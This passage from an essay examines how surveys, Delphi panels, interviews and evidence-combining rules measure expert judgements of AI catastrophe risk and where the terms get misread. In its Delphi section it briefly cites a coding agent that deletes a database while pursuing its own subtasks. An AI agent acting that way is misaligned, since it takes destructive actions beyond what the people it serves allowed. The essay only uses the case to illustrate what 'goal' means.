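- You know that two faces have no star, so up to four might. The most the evidence allows is 4/6, which is the **Plausibility**.
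- One in three of the faces you have seen has a star. If you take them as a guide to the rest, the **probability** is 1/3.

To apply this to catastrophe, Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C ÷ (C + N). The table applies these formulas to four possible experts from Lohn's brief.

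| Expert | [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mostly ignorant | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |
| Sceptic | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 25% | 99.85% |

The well-informed and mostly ignorant experts are the pair described earlier, who would both write 25% on a survey. The sceptic and the concerned expert give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, like those of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, but they see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree about how strong the evidence against it is. That is still a substantive disagreement, though a reader who saw only the probabilities might think it was about the evidence for catastrophe. Lohn offers this case only as a mathematical possibility,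 and thinks the real groups probably did differ in Belief, given the reasons they gave.

The rule for turning these numbers into a probability is the weakest part of the scheme because it leaves out I. An expert with a trace of evidence for catastrophe, none against it and almost total ignorance, [0.001, 0, 0.999], would get a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes seems at least as natural, and would change the earlier, mostly ignorant expert's probability from 25% to 50%.

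A Bayesian can reply that ordinary probability can already express ignorance by spreading belief over several possible probabilities. One expert might think AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 49% risk, which averages to 25%. A colleague might think the risk is 25% either way. If both had to bet on catastrophe today, they should accept the same odds. But research that settled how hard AI is to control would move the first expert to 1% or 49% and leave the colleague at 25%, so the first should be willing to pay far more for it.

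The same approach works for the die. It has between one and four stars, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. These bounds are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility. If each hidden face is equally likely to be starred or blank, the average chance is 5/12, or about 42%. If each hidden face instead has a one-in-three chance of a star, matching the share of visible faces with stars, the average is 1/3.

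Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure the evidence rarely justifies. The die example supports this, because you can't tell from the visible faces whether to use one half or one third. But an expert on AI would have just as much trouble explaining why N should be 0.003 and not 0.03. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility also try to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them. The more modest version of the proposal is to keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This avoids much of the difficulty.

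### Putting two experts together

Combining several experts' answers makes the arithmetic harder. Dempster's rule, the standard method in evidence theory, multiplies their numbers, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example of how this can go wrong. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also allows a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards every other pairing of their diagnoses as contradictory and scales 0.0001 up to 1. The combined result is that the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

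Defenders of the rule can say that the doctors caused this result by giving each other's diagnosis no chance. If we treat each doctor as 99% reliable and assign the remaining 1% to ignorance, the same rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour about 1.5%. Those figures are sensible, but the rule needs careful handling if a 1% doubt about each doctor can lower the tumour's figure from 100% to 1.5%. Yager's rule, an alternative, counts contradictions as ignorance. In the original example, it would give the tumour 0.01% and leave 99.99% unknown.

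Lohn works through a milder case, in which two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

| What the experts meant by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| "It won't happen" | Yager | 3% | 32% |

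If the rest of each expert's probability represents ignorance, both experts have found some reason to expect a catastrophe and none against, so their combined Belief is higher than either expert's figure. If the rest represents evidence against a catastrophe, both have independently found good reasons not to expect one, and their combined Belief is lower than either figure.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI researchers who read the same papers mostly don't. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a root of each expert's numbers, multiplies them together, and rescales the results. For these two experts, it gives a Belief of about 17%, almost the same as a plain average, whether they meant the rest as "it won't happen" or "I don't know". The Plausibility is 17% in the first case and 100% in the second.

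## Delphi panels and their rules for consensus

Lohn's rules combine experts' numbers after the experts have finished answering. On a Delphi panel, the experts see each other's answers while the panel is still running and can change their own.

Saeri and colleagues ran their panel online in three rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and gave them written definitions of 24 AI risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks they knew about and could add their reasons. In October they saw charts of the panel's ratings, other experts' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments, and could revise their answers. In November they did the same with October's results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

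### Why ratings move closer together

Experts' ratings often converge between rounds. Some experts may realise from the comments that they misread a definition, or may see an argument they hadn't considered. Others may follow the majority without being persuaded, and Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, add that some may do so just to end the survey. The ratings alone don't show which of these happened.

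Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, asked participants in three surveys why they had changed their scores. The surveys were about which outcomes cancer trials should measure, and the participants included patients, doctors and nurses. In only 2% of the 2,068 reasons that the researchers could classify, the participant reported now understanding the survey or the question differently. The most common reason, at 23%, was having had time to reflect. Another 21% involved considering someone else's point of view, and about two-thirds of those mentioned other people's scores. Seeing other people's scores can be a good reason to change one's own, since a surgeon who sees that patients care a lot about a side effect has learned something relevant.

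The 2% may understate how well feedback can correct misunderstandings. Participants in these surveys saw how others had scored each outcome but not their reasons, so they had little chance of discovering that they had read a question differently. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts both scores and written reasons.

Percentages alone can still affect people's answers. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) studied five panels of mental-health professionals, who judged which aspects of health and daily life were relevant to treating people with schizophrenia. Before the last round, participants saw what share of their panel had called each aspect relevant. Agreement usually rose further when that share was 75% or more and usually fell when it was lower, though only 11% of answers changed.

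Barrios and colleagues conclude that experts move towards a majority only when it is large. That is plausible, but they showed everyone the true percentages rather than randomly chosen ones, so the aspects with high agreement may have been the clearer cases. They also asked for the shortest possible list, which gave participants a reason to drop doubtful aspects when they saw them again. They cite an earlier study in which statistics changed more opinions than arguments did. If that is generally true, experts may converge more when they see only percentages than when they learn what the others had in mind.

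### How much agreement counts as consensus

A Delphi study needs a rule for deciding when its experts agree, but many studies have lacked one. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. Researchers concluded that their experts had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the ratings can usually find one that their panel meets.

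Where studies state a rule for consensus, it varies widely. Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 more recent studies in the health sciences, leaving out those that gave no criteria. The thresholds ran from 40% to 100% agreement, with a median of 75%. The same percentage can also mean different things, because some studies count only the experts who chose one particular answer on the scale, while others combine two neighbouring answers. In 12% of the studies, the reviewers couldn't tell how the researchers had calculated the percentage.

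The labels vary as well. If 70% of a panel agreed with a statement, that would be "moderate consensus" under the rule in *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials*, which counts even 51% as "weak consensus". Serafino, Trivedi and colleagues (2016) would call 70% "near consensus" in *Use of the Delphi process in paediatric cataract management*. The same figure would fall short in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, a reporting guideline developed through a Delphi study. For inclusion in that guideline, an item needed 75% of respondents to choose one of the top two answers on a seven-point scale.

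The length of the scale also matters. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, applied a 75% threshold to scales with three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the number of answer options that counted as agreement differed between scales.

### What the 272 experts concluded

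Saeri and colleagues had their experts divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. The threshold for catastrophic harm was, for example, a million deaths, which is lower than in the forecasting tournaments. The experts did this for each risk they knew about, under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are already doing but take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

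Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the four highest published averages.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

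Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations, for a total of five risks. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

The study has a consensus rule, but Saeri and colleagues didn't apply it to these probabilities. They argue, reasonably, that a rule designed for experts who choose one answer on a scale doesn't suit experts who spread points over several levels. The finding about 18 risks therefore describes an average and doesn't show that the experts agreed. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Some groups were also small enough for a few people to change the average noticeably. Only 34 experts said they knew about environmental harm, so three who were certain of catastrophe could have added almost nine percentage points to the average probability for that risk.

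The 18 figures also don't show the overall chance of a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But a single event can fall under several headings. An attack with an AI-designed bioweapon could count under dangerous capabilities and weapons, and some experts might also attribute it to competition between AI companies or a failure of governance. If the overlap were complete, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the risks, and they didn't ask for an overall probability.

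The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. The consensus rule applies to these ratings. The experts rated AI users and members of the public as the most vulnerable. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies.

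### How a divided panel can meet the rule

Saeri and colleagues define consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it. This rule is stricter than many of those above, but experts who are thinking of different things can still meet it.

Suppose 100 experts rate how vulnerable AI users are to loss of privacy, and 62 answer 5 ("extremely"), 30 answer 4 and 8 answer 3. The median is 5, with 62% of ratings on it and 92% within one point, so the item meets the rule for consensus. But the study defines this risk to include both AI systems that leak personal data and systems that infer private facts about people. Half of the 62 might be thinking of leaks and half of inferences, and each group might think the other danger is minor and deserves a 2.

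If the researchers asked about leaks alone, 31 experts would answer 5 and 31 would answer 2. If the other 38 kept their answers, the median would be 4, with only 30% of ratings on it and 69% within one point. A question about inferences alone would get the same result. The panel would have reached consensus on the combined question while being far from consensus on either part.

It is also unclear which rule the team used. The methods section requires more than 60% of ratings on the median, while a supplement on the study's design requires more than 50%. The chart captions mention only the 90% condition. An item with 55 ratings of 5, 37 of 4 and 8 of 3 would fail the rule in the methods section but pass the other two.

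Of the items with a median vulnerability rating of 5, the top of the scale, 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Some of the gap probably does reflect a real difference in agreement, since it is easier to agree that the public would suffer from mass disinformation than to agree on how badly a cloud-computing company would.

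But the end of the scale also makes agreement look stronger than it is. The first row of this table shows 100 invented experts whose views are centred on 3. In the second row, every expert's view is two points higher. Their views differ as much as before, but the experts who would choose 6 or 7 have to choose 5.

| Ratings centred on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | On the median | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
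| 3 | 7 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 7 | 38% | 86% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 24 | 69 | 69% | 93% |

The first group fails both conditions and the second passes both. The median can be 5 only if about half of the experts chose 5, but it can be 3 even if hardly anyone chose 3. If 45 experts answered 1, 10 answered 3 and 45 answered 5, the median would be 3, "moderately vulnerable", though only ten experts chose it. Such a split could mean that the experts disagree about the facts or that they read the question differently.

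### What the experts wrote

Saeri and colleagues published three to five excerpts from the experts' comments on each risk, chosen partly for being representative. The excerpts show that experts understood several of the study's main terms differently, but they can't show how many experts read a question in a particular way.

The clearest case is the item on AI welfare, which covered the treatment of AI systems that might be able to feel. None of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale included harm to an AI system, so the team told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. One expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk was "nothing", but that if AI could suffer, the suffering might far exceed all that factory farming has caused. Another also thought that current AI almost certainly has no welfare to protect, but called low and medium levels of harm nearly certain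 because people would make bad decisions in the mistaken belief that it does. These two experts may agree about AI systems, and their answers differed so much because only one of them was counting harm to humans.

A third expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as the only vulnerable group, reasoning that they would bear responsibility for creating a conscious being. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main charts and warned that its low ratings don't mean experts thought it unimportant. But they still counted it in the finding that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Reporting the result for the other 23 would have been more consistent.

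Experts also measured harm in different ways. One wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold "of $20b per year", apparently having spread the scale's $100 billion over five years. On that reading, catastrophe is close to certain. Another expert, rating the same risk, imagined a scammer manipulating someone with access to a hospital or power grid, and gave a 5% chance of severe harm, one level below catastrophic. The first expert was adding up all scams worldwide, while the second was considering a single attack. The scale allows both readings because it describes catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse" but also gives a figure of $100 billion. Scams that cost $20 billion a year would reach that figure in five years without causing a collapse.

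Several experts noticed such problems themselves. One asked whether harm meant the total damage or the difference from a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work. These patients are less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test they wouldn't get anyway, it isn't obvious how many deaths to blame on the formula. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

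It was also unclear how to rate a risk that mainly makes other risks worse. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, because it leads to unsafe products and dangerous races between developers. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because they thought its consequences belonged under other headings. Their ratings reflect different ways of counting harm, as well as any difference between the risks.

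The team defined "vulnerable" as a combination of how exposed a group is to a risk and how much it would suffer. For misinformation, one expert raised the ratings for AI developers because of lawsuits and fines. Another gave developers a high rating because false information could fool their own staff and models. Both had reason to see developers as vulnerable, but a government trying to protect them from misinformation would need to know which danger the experts meant. On attacks against AI systems, a third expert disagreed with the high rating for users, arguing that users suffer the consequences but only developers and the companies deploying AI are exposed.

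The word "responsible" caused similar trouble, since its definition combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm. One expert rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, comparing them to judges, who aren't responsible for crimes. But the same expert wrote that governance actors should require others to deal with the risk, which is close to what experts who gave high ratings wanted governance actors to do. If we apply Chalmers' test and ban the word "responsible", much of the disagreement seems to disappear.

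Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, and disagreement about responsibility as largely about values. The comments suggest that both disagreements were also partly about what the words meant.

Experts also had different ideas of what the "pragmatic mitigations" would be. The team had avoided a more detailed description, fearing that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor experts on numbers that meant little to them. One expert on misaligned AI expected much of the benefit to come from slowing down AI progress and forcing labs to adopt basic security. An expert on the loss of human autonomy pictured cheaper steps, such as labelling the source of content and letting people choose their default software. These experts had some reason to picture different measures because they were rating different risks, but slowing down AI would affect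 both. A third expert objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on nuclear safety. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore averages over several imagined policies and can't be used to estimate the effect of any one of them.

### What written reasons can and can't fix

Saeri and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that written reasons expose misunderstandings, which experts can then correct in the next round. The comments show this happening to some extent. After reading what others had written, one expert came to see competition between AI developers as a cause of other severe harms and rated it as more severe. A summary of the comments also included the view that AI systems have no real goals. An expert replied that a coding agent that deletes a database while working through its own list of subtasks is pursuing a goal in the relevant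 sense. Readers of that exchange could see that the two sides were using "goal" differently, which a one-off survey would not have shown because it would have recorded only their ratings.

However, exposing a difference doesn't always resolve it. The expert who compared regulators to judges had seen the other ratings and kept their own low rating. Experts didn't have to give reasons, and an expert whose rating matches the majority's has little incentive to explain it or to check what everyone else meant. Later rounds pre-filled each expert's previous answers, so leaving an answer unchanged took no effort. Schifano and Niederberger describe a randomised experiment in which experts revised their judgements less often when they could see their earlier responses. Pre-filled answers may keep experts from following the majority, but they may also preserve misreadings.

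Some panels also change the wording. In *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy*, the organisers could reword any statement that missed the threshold and put it to another vote. Rewording can fix a confusing statement, but it can also make a clear one vague enough for everybody to accept. It doesn't help with statements that pass the first time, as the invented privacy item would, because nobody has a reason to reword them.

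A Delphi panel handles differences in meaning better when its task is to agree on a definition. Sudore, Lum and colleagues (2017), in *Defining Advance Care Planning for Adults*, asked 52 experts to define a term that doctors already used widely. The experts disagreed about whether it referred mainly to conversations or to written instructions, and about whether it covered present decisions or only future ones. They took ten rounds to agree on a one-sentence definition and a statement of goals. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale for AI harms. Before anyone estimated the likelihood of a $100 billion harm, its experts would have to decide whether that figure meant the damage from one disaster or the total losses from five years of scams.

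## Think-aloud interviews, probes and open answers

An expert on a Delphi panel can misread a question without writing anything that reveals it. In a cognitive interview, the interviewer asks people how they understood the question. The University of Michigan's survey guidelines describe the usual form, in which a small, deliberately chosen group of people each answer a survey question and then explain how and why they answered as they did. Interviewers mostly want to find faults in the question before the real survey, so they care more about how people reached their answers than about the answers.

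In *Cognitive Interviewing* (2005), Gordon Willis describes an arithmetic problem he read aloud to first and second graders. A poodle has nine puppies and a collie has five. How many more puppies does the poodle have? A child who answers "nine" may be unable to subtract, or may have heard only "how many puppies does the poodle have?" The answer alone doesn't show which, but asking the child to repeat the question in their own words probably would.

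An earlier how-to guide by Willis (1999) covers two techniques, thinking aloud and verbal probing. In thinking aloud, respondents say what they are thinking as they work out an answer, and the interviewer does little except keep them talking. In verbal probing, the interviewer asks specific questions about the whole survey question ("In your own words, what does this question mean to you?") or one phrase in it ("What did you take 'catastrophic' to include?"). Interviewers can script these probes in advance or improvise them.

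Researchers then go through the notes or recordings and sort the problems into types. *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews* (Conrad and Blair, 2004) uses four: lexical (what a word means), logical (such as "and", "or" and hidden assumptions), temporal (which period the question covers) and computational (mainly memory and mental arithmetic). The researchers rewrite the faulty questions and test them again.

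Thinking aloud works best when people reach an answer in steps. It reveals little about an opinion they formed long ago, because they only have to retrieve it. An AI researcher who has been telling people "about 10%" for years will say 10% and have nothing to add, so the interviewer will need probes.

### One question, three rounds

In this invented example, an interviewer asks five AI researchers AI Impacts' question about the chance of progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The interviewer then asks what outcomes they counted and what period they had in mind.

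| Researcher | Answer | What the interview reveals | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Counted any future in which AI makes the major decisions, even if people live well | "disempowerment" |
| 2 | 10% | Counted only extinction, because nothing else seemed as severe | "similarly" |
| 3 | 30% | Counted a dictator who uses AI to stay in power forever | "the human species" |
| 4 | 2% | Considered only the next 30 years, because anything later seemed unknowable | No period given |
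| 5 | 5% | Left out people using AI to make a virus, because AI itself wouldn't be the killer | "causing" |

Four of these problems are about what words mean, and one is about the time period. The team replaces the question with three, each covering the period up to 2100 and including both AI that acts on its own and people who use it. The first is about everyone dying, the second about people surviving while AI systems permanently control the major decisions, and the third about a small group using AI to hold permanent power over everyone else. Researchers 1 and 2 gave identical answers to the original question, but Researcher 1 now gives 1% for extinction and 9% for AI control, while Researcher 2 gives 10% and 20%.

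For the second round the team recruits five new people, since the first five know which words the team is unsure about. Most have no trouble, but one counts a world in which people happily leave decisions to AI and could take them back if they wished, while another doesn't. The team adds "and people could not take back control even if they wanted to" and tests the question a third time. It can stop when a round produces no misreading that would change the answers much.

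The readings in the table are invented but plausible, since the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 also disagreed about whether a future under AI control had to be bad to count as disempowerment.

Katja Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team "tested and honed" its survey questions by having people take the survey while talking aloud about what the questions meant and how they would answer. She doesn't report there how many people took part, what they misread or which questions the team changed, so readers of the FAQ can't tell whether any testers had trouble with "disempowerment". Grace does explain that the term was meant to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive.

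AI Impacts also asks a random subset of respondents follow-up questions, which they answer in their own words. Sorting those answers by what people took "disempowerment" to mean would be an easy way to learn more. Unlike changing the original question, it would keep the survey results comparable with those from earlier surveys.

### How many interviews are enough?

Researchers commonly conduct 5 to 15 interviews per round, according to the University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviews Best Practices* (2007). Blair and Conrad (2011, *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*) deliberately damaged the wording of 60 survey questions to find out what such small rounds miss. Ten interviewers tested the questions on 90 people from the Ann Arbor area, and the interviews revealed 210 different problems. Blair and Conrad then drew random sets of interviews from the 90 to work out how many problems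 a smaller study would have found. Five interviews found 22% of them on average, 20 found half, and 50 found about 80%. The most serious problems tended to appear early, but some were still missing after 80 interviews.

A carefully drafted survey should have fewer problems than one its designers have sabotaged, but the chance of finding any particular problem follows the same formula. If a share *p* of people misread a question, and the interviewer notices a misreading with probability *d*, the chance of noticing it at least once in *n* interviews is

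1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ.

If one AI researcher in ten counts a comfortable life under AI control as "disempowerment", and interviewers notice this in half of their interviews with such researchers, ten interviews have only a 40% chance of revealing it. A 90% chance would take 45 interviews. If a third of researchers read the word that way, ten interviews would have an 84% chance. Small rounds of interviews will therefore usually reveal common misreadings but often miss rare ones. A rare misreading will seldom change the median answer much, but it can affect the mean. If it leads a tenth of respondents to answer 50% instead of 5%, the mean rises by 4.5 percentage points.

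Hidden disagreement is also hard to notice. Blair and Conrad point out that people tend to get stuck when they don't understand a question, but answer as if nothing were wrong when they misunderstand it.

Even when an interviewee says something revealing, listeners may disagree about what it reveals. In Conrad and Blair's experiment, eight interviewers conducted five interviews each, and four coders listened to all 40 recordings. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between interviewers and coders, kappa was 0.31 on whether a respondent had a problem with a question, and 0.43 on the type of problem when they agreed there was one. Two or more coders heard about 21% of the problems that at least one coder heard, and all four heard about 1%.

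In a later experiment by the same pair, judges again disagreed about individual remarks but reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed repair, according to Conrad's research page, *Cognitive Interviewing*. A set of interviews can therefore be good evidence that a question is faulty, even if a single interview is weak evidence that a particular expert misread it.

### Probes that suggest the answer

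Interviewers can also create the misreadings they report. In Conrad and Blair's experiment, experienced interviewers used 36% of their probes to ask about a term that the respondent had shown no sign of misunderstanding. A respondent may understand a word well enough to answer the question but struggle to define it, and a coder may mistake that struggle for a problem with the question.

Yes-or-no probes, like agreement scales, also encourage acquiescence. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inventing an unlikely reading of each of 45 survey questions. One question asked how important it was that people be judged by their own actions and not their family's. Interviewers asked 41 respondents whether they had thought primarily of judgments by strangers, and asked another 26 whom they had pictured doing the judging. Across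 all the questions, respondents accepted the unlikely reading in response to 45% of the yes-or-no probes and volunteered it in response to 23% of the open ones.

Some of the extra agreement may be genuine, since recognising a thought is easier than putting it into words. But the effect depended heavily on education.

| Share of probes that produced the unlikely reading | Yes-or-no probe | Open probe |
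|---|---|---|
| Respondents without a bachelor's degree | 53% | 21% |
| Respondents with a bachelor's degree or more | 31% | 26% |

Nearly all AI experts have degrees, so yes-or-no probes may mislead them less. But the experiment was about everyday attitudes, and experts asked about AI in 2100 may not have settled views. If an interviewer asks whether they included a permanent dictatorship, they may decide on the spot that they did. It is safer to ask what they included before mentioning particular outcomes.

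### What "most worries you" measures

Another way to avoid suggesting answers is to let people write their own. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London sent AI researchers a survey that asked for their one greatest worry, and 3,718 of the 4,260 respondents wrote an answer.

The team tried sorting the answers with software, found this unhelpful, and sorted them by hand. One researcher first sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 codes and gave each answer up to three of them. It gave the code for existential risk to 3.4% of the answers, which came from about 126 people.

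This 3% doesn't contradict the median of 5% in AI Impacts' surveys, because people can give extinction a sizeable chance and still worry more about something else. Someone could also give extinction a 0.1% chance and name it as their biggest worry, because nothing else would be as bad. So neither figure can be used to estimate the other.

Asking for "one thing" also hides other worries. Elsewhere in the same survey, respondents chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, and the use of data without consent was among the three most common choices. In the open answers, only 4% mentioned privacy and 1% mentioned training data.

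The 3% is also the result of a narrow definition of existential risk. The coders could have put an answer about AI escaping human control under existential risk, alignment and control (4.0%), disempowerment (1.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) or safety (1.6%). One answer under "safety" was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which might well be about extinction. The five shares add up to 12%, but some answers had more than one code, so the share with at least one of the five is between 4% and 12%, which still means that most researchers named other worries.

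Worries about misuse are harder to classify. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case. Most left it unclear who would misuse AI, whether the misuse would be deliberate, and what would happen. The team used "malicious use" for intentional harm and "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use. But its example of "misuse" is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds intentional.

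A respondent who wrote "misuse" may have pictured a student cheating in an exam or a terrorist designing a virus to kill most of humanity. The virus could be an existential risk, but the answer would still count as misuse. An interviewer would ask "Misused by whom, to do what?", and an online survey could ask the same question in a second text box.

Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. O'Donovan and colleagues give no figure for agreement between coders. Such a figure would be useful, because agreement was so low in Conrad and Blair's experiment.

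### Twenty-five researchers on self-improving AI

Longer interviews let researchers explain what they agree with. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This proportion can't be applied to the whole field, because the team invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on related topics, and recruited others through recommendations and professional contacts.

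Most participants expected AI to get better at programming, then take over parts of research, and eventually run whole research projects. Nearly all accepted that recursive improvement, in which AI builds better AI that in turn builds better AI, was possible. Only two clearly dismissed it. They disagreed about when it would happen and whether it would lead to explosive growth, and 16 raised technical doubts about such growth. They also disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, but almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent.

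Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, locates the dispute in the word "recursive", not in "self-improvement". The participants accepted that AI can help to improve AI, but disagreed about whether the improvements would build on each other in a runaway process. Suppose AI's first contribution speeds up research by 10 percentage points. If each later gain is half the size of the one before, the total levels off at 20 points. If each is a tenth larger than the one before, the gains keep growing. Both count as self-improvement, so an agreement-scale item such as "AI will be able to improve itself" could get nearly unanimous support from people who expect very different futures.

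Field and colleagues gave participants definitions of the main terms as they came up. This made the answers easier to compare, but the interviews didn't test how participants would have understood the terms on their own. The definitions also left room for different readings. The study counted AI as automating research if it could "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, which coding assistants arguably did already. Field and colleagues had adapted this from a stricter definition, which required AI to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Someone could think AI that met the stricter definition was an urgent matter but see AI that met only the looser one as routine.

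The paper defines "intelligence explosion" in two ways. One definition refers to "exponential growth", while the one in the interview questions refers to "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". Growth of 3% a year is exponential, but few people would find it beyond their comprehension.

As in the London survey, the counts depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. Field developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify participants' positions for the charts. In one chart, 10 of the 20 participants with a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable AI for internal use, four expected public release and six gave a more complicated answer. But in the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected such systems to be "increasingly reserved" for internal use at companies or governments. Both counts may be defensible,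 because someone who expected companies to sell a weaker version and keep the best one could be counted among the 17 but not the 10.

### Comparing how people use a scale

Interviews take too long to repeat with thousands of respondents. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues described a method that works within an ordinary survey. Respondents rate their own situation and a few short descriptions of invented people or cases, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same vignettes, so differences in those ratings show differences in how people use the scale. King's team asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each self-rating with the same person's vignette ratings.

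Researchers could try the same method on AI risk. For example, three experts might rate the danger of AI from 1 ("slight") to 5 ("extreme") and use the same scale to rate two invented technologies, one with a 1% chance of killing a million people by 2100 and the other with a 10% chance.

| Expert | 1% technology | 10% technology | AI | Where the expert places AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | Level with the 10% technology |
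| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | Level with the 1% technology |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | Above the 10% technology |

A and B both rate AI at 4, but B considers it much less dangerous than A does. C rates it at 3 but considers it the most dangerous. An ordinary survey would record only the ratings and rank C as the least worried. The vignettes help separate how worried people are from how much worry they think a rating requires, which agreement scales can't do. They could help with items like the one in Field's 2025 survey about whether researchers "should be concerned".

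The vignette method rests on two assumptions. The first is that people apply the scale to the vignettes in the same way as to AI, but an expert who is more forgiving of their own field would not. The second is that people understand the vignettes alike. If A imagines a million deaths in a week and B imagines them spread over decades, their ratings will differ for reasons unrelated to the scale. Researchers can test the vignettes in cognitive interviews first, but vignettes can't establish what people mean by the danger of AI. If A was thinking of extinction and B of job losses, their ratings would still appear on the same scale in the table, and researchers would have to ask them what they meant to discover the difference.

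## Turning vague claims into questions that can be settled

Interviews and vignettes help researchers find out how experts understood a question, while forecasting researchers try to write questions that leave less room for interpretation. They replace vague terms with something observable (operationalization) and specify the conditions under which the question will count as having come true (resolution criteria). *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030", where interpretability means understanding what happens inside AI models. The finished question has to describe the progress exactly enough that nobody can later dispute whether it was "major".

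### From a claim to a question

A question writer can work in six steps:

1. Name the vague term.
2. List what people might mean by it.
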